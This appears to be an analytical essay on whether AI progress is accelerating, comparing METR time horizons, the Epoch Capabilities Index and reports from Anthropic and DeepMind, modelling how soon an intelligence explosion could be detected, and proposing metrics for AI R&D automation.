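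*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. Calculated from Naam's numbers, the real-work horizons were only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October.

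This is good evidence that a company can't rely on a model with a 27-hour horizon to finish a day's work. The exact ratios are less trustworthy, because Naam derived the benchmark horizons from the Epoch index instead of using METR's direct measurements, and because 80% reliability is a harsh requirement when real requests are unclear. If a fifth of requests were impossible as written, even a perfect model could complete at most 80% of them, regardless of task length.

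### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that month, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. Epoch AI puts the rise for models without reasoning training at 6 points a year.

Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Extending the earlier linear trend gives about 168 at the model's release date and 174 roughly five months later. The 90% interval around a recent score is about three points either way, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2 a week later, so the jump is probably real. But two models released in the same month can't establish a new trend.

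A straight line on Epoch's index and an exponential curve on METR's graph can describe the same progress. The index and METR's formula rest on the same statistical theory, which is also used to score school tests. In its simplest form, the odds that a model answers a question correctly depend on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. Each extra point of ability multiplies those odds by the same factor, so when the score rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, as with chess ratings. In METR's formula, a represents ability and the horizon is 2^(a/b). If a rises by the same amount each year while b stays constant, the horizon grows exponentially.

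Cunningham and colleagues estimate that tripling the efficiency of AI software adds about seven points. At that rate, 14 points a year is equivalent to ninefold annual growth in effective computing power, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, and 28 points a year would be equivalent to 81-fold growth.

But this doesn't mean that ability truly grows exponentially either. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal units as temperature does, where one degree Celsius is the same increase anywhere on the scale. A one-point gain might be trivial in one part of an AI scale and make a model useful for the first time in another. The index can show that one model is better than another, but not reliably how much better.

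A sudden bend in a trend is harder to explain by the choice of scale, because a smooth change of scale can't create one. Both trends seem to have bent upward in 2024. In another analysis, Epoch AI finds that the index began growing 90% faster that April, and METR's horizon 40% faster that October.

In April 2026, Epoch AI found the bend in three measures that rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. A fourth, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed steady progress instead. On that measure, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. It also had few results from before reasoning models arrived, so Epoch AI might have missed a bend there.

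### Evidence from inside the companies

Public scores can't show why progress sped up. A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until 29 October, to look for the cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's pace on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled since October 2025.

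Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

Epoch's public scores give similar figures. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 150.0 in November 2025, or 13.5 points a year. It then rose to 174 in less than a year, a pace of 25 points a year, which is 1.9 times as fast. The best score from any company rose by about 21 points over nearly the same period, 1.5 times the earlier trend. Anthropic was about three points behind the leader in November 2025, so part of its speed-up was catching up. METR suggests two other reasons why Anthropic sped up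 more than the field did. Earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's models, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means that without AI, Anthropic would have progressed only about 1.2 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

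Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available to selected organisations in April, scored well above the company's previous trend. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human work, without significant help from AI. More training compute may also have contributed. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought that AI made researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain the jump.

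METR's 80% can only be right if AI's contribution grew quickly between the development of that model and October, which is plausible. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that this more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. In any case, the low estimate of AI's help is for spring and the high one is for autumn, so they don't contradict each other.

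Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, usually with a person's help, but its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, DeepMind attributed the result to more computing power and organisational investment.

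In an interview published on 29 November, however, the DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's role in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. AI may have become more useful since the October report. It could also be doing a large share of the work without speeding up progress, if the work is getting harder. The October report is better evidence about the pace of progress because it relied on an index rather than an executive's impression.

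Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have been the main driver of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of these models' training compute have typically been too high.

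If outsiders overestimate how much computing power went into a model, they underestimate how much of its improvement came from software. Kaplan's account therefore supports METR's view that larger training runs don't explain the acceleration, but it doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. Researchers also need computing power to test algorithms, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company that buys more chips for experiments may find better algorithms without training a larger model.

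### How to read one increase in pace

Suppose the index is rising by 14 points a year and its pace then doubles within a year. At least three paths fit this. On one, the pace doubles once, halfway through the year, and then stays constant, so effective computing power grows exponentially at a faster rate. On another, effective computing power follows a hyperbola, so the pace keeps rising. On a third, the index is passing through the steep middle of an S-curve and is about to slow down.

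| Path | Pace at the start | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months | Points gained in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster exponential | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 21 |
| Hyperbola | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 19 |
| S-curve | 1 | 1.7 | 2 | 1.7 | 22 |

After a year, the totals differ by at most about three points, which is no more than the usual error in a single score. But at month 24 the hyperbola reaches infinity, while the S-curve has returned to its original pace.

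Each path also has a plausible cause. AI tools might make researchers permanently twice as productive, each better model might speed up work on the next, or a new training method might bring large gains that run out. Epoch's April analysis compared eight kinds of curve. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for the rest, predicted later results best across the three measures that had sped up. But several curves that keep getting steeper also did well, so the data were not enough to determine the rate of growth.

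People who accept METR's finding draw different conclusions from it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR observed no bottlenecks, and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the finding strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating once it does. Extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress, which counts against the view that scarce computing power would prevent such a gain from the start. Computing power could still become a bottleneck later. Davidson's reading fits the evidence better, because one measured doubling is weak evidence about whether the pace will double again.

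Higher spending makes the pace harder to interpret. At seven points for each tripling of effective computing power, a company that triples both its training compute and its software efficiency every year gains 14 points a year. If it starts increasing its training compute ninefold a year instead, it gains 21, although AI plays no greater part in the research. A second company whose training compute only triples each year would also gain 21 if AI helped its researchers improve software efficiency ninefold a year. If spending then levelled off, the first company would gain seven points a year and the second 14, as long as their software kept improving at the same rates.

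## How soon the curves can be told apart

A single doubling of the pace of AI progress fits several curves, but a longer record should rule some of them out. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* calculates how long that record has to be for an observer with nearly ideal information. Such an observer can recognise an explosion early if progress comes in many small steps, but if the steps are large, they can recognise one only when the explosion is almost over.

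### Steady or accelerating

In the paper's model, improvements arrive at random moments, and each raises capability by the same percentage. On the steady path, the average wait between improvements stays constant, so growth is exponential. On the accelerating path, each improvement shortens the average wait by a fixed percentage, so infinitely many improvements occur in a finite time. The observer records the first n waits, then makes a single decision about which path produced them.

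Chance makes this hard. If the average wait is 4.5 months, a fifth of all waits are shorter than one month and a tenth are longer than ten, so a few quick improvements in a row prove little. The number of improvements the observer needs is approximately

n = (12z²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the amount each improvement adds to the logarithm of the arrival rate, and z depends on how much risk of error the observer accepts. For a 5% risk on either path, z is 1.645 and the top of the fraction is 3.19.

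Weaker acceleration takes more improvements to detect, but not proportionally more. If the acceleration is one-eighth as strong, the observer needs four times as many improvements. The two paths move further apart with each improvement, so the latest waits are the most informative. The total evidence grows with the cube of n, so a record twice as long provides eight times as much evidence.

The table gives exact numbers for the exponents that produce the 19-month explosion (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01) and a starting pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months.

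| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left | Likely range of months left | Share of the initially expected time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 9.4–10.8 | 60% |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 4.4–6.9 | 33% |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 0.9–2.8 | 9% |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 0.1–0.6 | 1% |

If each improvement doubles capability, an observer who has seen eight of them still has a 6.4% risk of picking the wrong curve. After the ninth, capability is 512 times its starting level and progress is about 11 times as fast as at the start. An observer who sees every 1% gain can tell the curves apart when capability has risen less than fourfold and the pace of progress has risen by only two-thirds.

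Even an observer who knows which path technology is following cannot date the explosion precisely. When each improvement is a doubling, the time left is usually between 2.1 and 7.1 times the current average doubling time, and this relative range never narrows as the explosion approaches. A government that needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time has to start while doublings still take at least 5.6 months on average. In this example they take 4.5 months at the outset, so it is already too late to have that chance.

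### Why real observers do worse

The observer in this test knows the original pace, how strong the acceleration would be and when it would have begun, but nobody watching AI knows any of these. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* suggests but does not prove that not knowing the original pace raises the number of improvements needed to tell the curves apart by about 59%. For doublings, that would mean roughly 14 instead of 9, leaving an average of only about two weeks.

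If the strength of the acceleration is unknown, no fixed number of improvements is always enough to detect it, because a weak enough acceleration looks just like steady progress. Checking the data after every improvement also raises the risk of a false alarm above 5%. The paper leaves open how to set an alarm that can go off at any time and how to detect an acceleration that begins partway through the record.

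It is also unclear what to count as an advance. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 families of related results, and three were withdrawn the next day because of a sign error. Depending on the counting rule, the release contained 722 advances, 719, 372 or the handful that mathematicians will still use in ten years. In AI research, outsiders mostly see new models, which each combine many improvements and come out when the company chooses.

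Finally, the test allows only two answers, and both would be wrong if the waits had shortened for another reason, such as a lasting one-off increase in pace or the steep middle of an S-curve. People inside a company have information that the model leaves out, such as which experiments AI systems designed. This could help them more than a longer list of dates.

### Why the dates have a long tail

Forecasts of an explosion are most uncertain when r, the returns to research effort, could be close to 1. In the continuous version of the model, the time until the equation reaches infinity is inversely proportional to r − 1. With the starting pace used above, that time is about 17 months if r is 1.39, 5.4 years if r is 1.1 and 54 years if r is 1.01.

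*The Singularity Has a Distribution* illustrates the effect with a distribution of r that matches the 90% interval for computer vision, 0.73 to 2.09. This gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait for an explosion is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. At very long times, the chance of waiting longer than a given time only halves when that time doubles, so the average wait is infinite, even though every value of r above 1 gives an explosion at a finite date. A forecast of this kind needs a median and a range instead of an average.

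The slowest explosions are the hardest to tell from exponential growth. With r at 1.01, the formula gives about 87 doublings before the two can be told apart, which is an improvement by a factor of 10²⁶. Physical limits would probably change the path long before then.

### What data over a limited range can show

All these calculations assume that the same law holds for every improvement. Ord warns that without this assumption, we cannot tell from data over a limited range whether a singularity will follow.

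Growth might follow a hyperbola until A reaches 1,000 and an exponential afterwards. Data from below 1,000 would then fit a hyperbola perfectly, even though no singularity would follow. Growth could just as well be steady up to 1,000 and hyperbolic beyond it. Growth can also look explosive when a fixed delay rules out a singularity. In the delayed version of the model in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, with the same exponents and a delay of three months, the number of digits in A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

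Ord still counts a measured growth exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. Near the threshold, small differences in the exponent completely change the long-run path, and measurements of intelligence are too rough to detect them. Ord would also look at how the exponent is changing and at how far and how fast the generation time can fall.

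Disagreement about what drives progress makes the data harder still to interpret. Toner, Beers and colleagues report on a workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts held in July 2025. In *When AI Builds AI* (2026), Toner, Beers and colleagues describe four ways in which the automation of AI research could develop:

- an explosion, in which AI takes over more and more of the work and each gain speeds up the next;
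- a fizzle, in which automation spreads but its results are too small to keep progress accelerating;
- a bottleneck, in which tasks that AI cannot do limit the whole;
- an "expanding pie", in which further progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work.

People who hold these views can interpret the same evidence to fit their own. When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those expecting slow progress could see a lack of general intelligence, while those expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools. When AI takes over more research tasks, those expecting fast progress see a feedback loop getting stronger, while those expecting slow progress see the easy tasks running out. The workshop concluded that new data might not resolve the disagreement in advance. Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating beforehand what evidence would change their minds.

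### What each path predicts

The table compares the paths in their simplest forms. In it, generation time covers rounds of improvement in any technology, not only in AI.

| Path | Growth rate as the level rises | Results per unit of research effort | Generation time | Need for human researchers | Economic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | Nearly steady, then falls to zero | Fall to nothing near the ceiling | May shorten, with little gain near the ceiling | Extra researchers, human or AI, cannot raise the ceiling | Growth fades after technology levels off |
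| Linear | Halves with each doubling of the level | Constant absolute gains; extra effort helps only at the slow step | Stops getting shorter | Lasts if people do the slow step | Grows by a shrinking percentage |
| Population-bounded | Depends on growth in the research workforce | Each percentage gain takes more effort | Stays close to the pace of human work | Permanent | Growth per person slows if the workforce stops growing |
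| Hyperbolic | Keeps rising | Gains may get harder, but AI research effort grows faster | Shrinks towards zero | Disappears | Accelerates, perhaps after a long delay |
| Decline | Below zero | Too small to replace what is lost | Lengthens, or rounds stop | People lose skills faster than they relearn them | Falls, and does not recover when spending does |

Each path also has an observation that would count strongly against it:

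| Path | Strong evidence against it |
|---|---|
| S-curve | Capability far exceeds a ceiling that forecasters named in advance, without slowing |
| Linear | The yearly gain keeps growing in proportion to the level, on a scale chosen in advance |
| Population-bounded | Progress keeps its pace over several generations while far fewer people do, direct or check the research |
| Hyperbolic | AI does all the research with constant computing power, and each doubling takes longer than the last |
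| Decline | The best crop yields, chips and surgical results keep improving in most countries |

Anyone forecasting an S-curve has to state how high its ceiling is, because no amount of growth can disprove a ceiling of unknown height. A linear forecast also needs a scale agreed in advance, and every forecaster has to specify whether they are predicting AI capability, technology in general or economic output.

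The growth rate alone is a poor way to tell the paths apart, because it falls on an S-curve near its ceiling, on a straight line and on a population-bounded path with a constant workforce. These three respond differently if the number of researchers doubles. Population-bounded progress speeds up, progress near a ceiling barely changes, and linear progress speeds up only if the new people can work on the slow step. An experiment that changes one input can therefore reveal more than a longer series of past growth rates.

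### Varying researchers and computing power separately

AI companies hired people and bought computing power at the same time, so it is hard to tell from historical data what each contributed. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each researcher innovates. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary the amount of research labour each team gets.

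Suppose a standard team makes training 10% more efficient in three months, and a team with twice the people and twice the computing power achieves 20%. If a team with twice the people but no extra computing power achieves 18%, labour can largely make up for scarce computing power. If it achieves 11%, computing power is the bottleneck.

Such a trial would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers, which is cheaper and closer to conditions in an explosion. An even cheaper option is for companies to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be guesses, but a company could collect them within days.

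Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the debate. Testing whether an idea works at the scale of a leading model takes enough computing power to train one, which few organisations have. And a three-month trial can't show how quickly ideas get harder to find over several years. For now, the main published evidence on whether labour can replace computing power is Whitfill and Wu's comparison of four companies, which Cunningham and colleagues call inconclusive.

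### Reporting generation times

Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of data, and for reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

Only shorter rounds can lead to a singularity, so a company's doubling time can't replace the generation time. A loop that doubles capability in one month has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two months, but its generation time is half as long.

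The dates of public releases are only a rough substitute, because companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. Toner and colleagues therefore want companies to disclose how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. It would also help to know how much of each round is spent on experiments, training and safety tests, since better software may shorten some of these more than others.

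### Measuring how much of the research AI does

Toner and colleagues propose counting the improvements for which an AI system would deserve first authorship. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produced. Such counts would need to give large advances more weight. If AI made 90 small improvements and people made 10 that accounted for most of the gain, a share of 90% would overstate how close research was to running without people.

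Most published figures describe activity or opinion. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* cites OpenAI's report that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent time for each human workday. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. They also cite an Anthropic test of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. This test comes closest to measuring judgement, but a better choice at one point in a project does not necessarily produce an advance.

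*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. They include how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, how it divides its computing power between activities, and how much of its research budget goes on computing. A shift from writing code to reviewing AI's work would be good evidence of automation in practice. A fall in staff numbers would probably come late, because people can become more valuable while they still do the tasks that slow down everything else.

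Companies may be unwilling to publish such figures because they can reveal research plans. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report them confidentially to governments, perhaps combined into totals for the whole industry. Nearly all the information now comes from voluntary disclosures, which Toner and colleagues call patchy.

### Efficiency with computing power held fixed

Better AI may come from better methods or from more computing power. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose separating the two by measuring how much less computing power is needed each year to reach a given level of performance, both in training a model and in running it. Toner and colleagues propose a similar measure and report that some companies have begun to use one. If these efficiency gains sped up while spending on research computing stayed the same, that would be much better evidence of a software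 feedback loop than a rising benchmark score.

Existing outside estimates differ. Cunningham and colleagues list two for the whole process of building a model, one of 3.5-fold and one of tenfold improvement a year. At those rates, efficiency doubles every 6.6 months or every 3.6 months. In the 19-month example, progress would speed up from the slower rate to the faster one only after more than two doublings of capability. Uncertainty about the current pace could therefore hide the start of an explosion or make one seem to have started when it hasn't. Estimates for models released since 2024 are especially weak because companies seldom say how much computing power they used. Publishing this number would be one of the simplest ways to improve the estimates.

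The measure doesn't track the best score, which could stay at 75% on a test while reaching 50% took less computing power every year. The measured efficiency gain also depends on the amount of computing power used in the comparison. In one comparison that Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times as large. Companies would therefore need to report efficiency at several fixed amounts of computing power.
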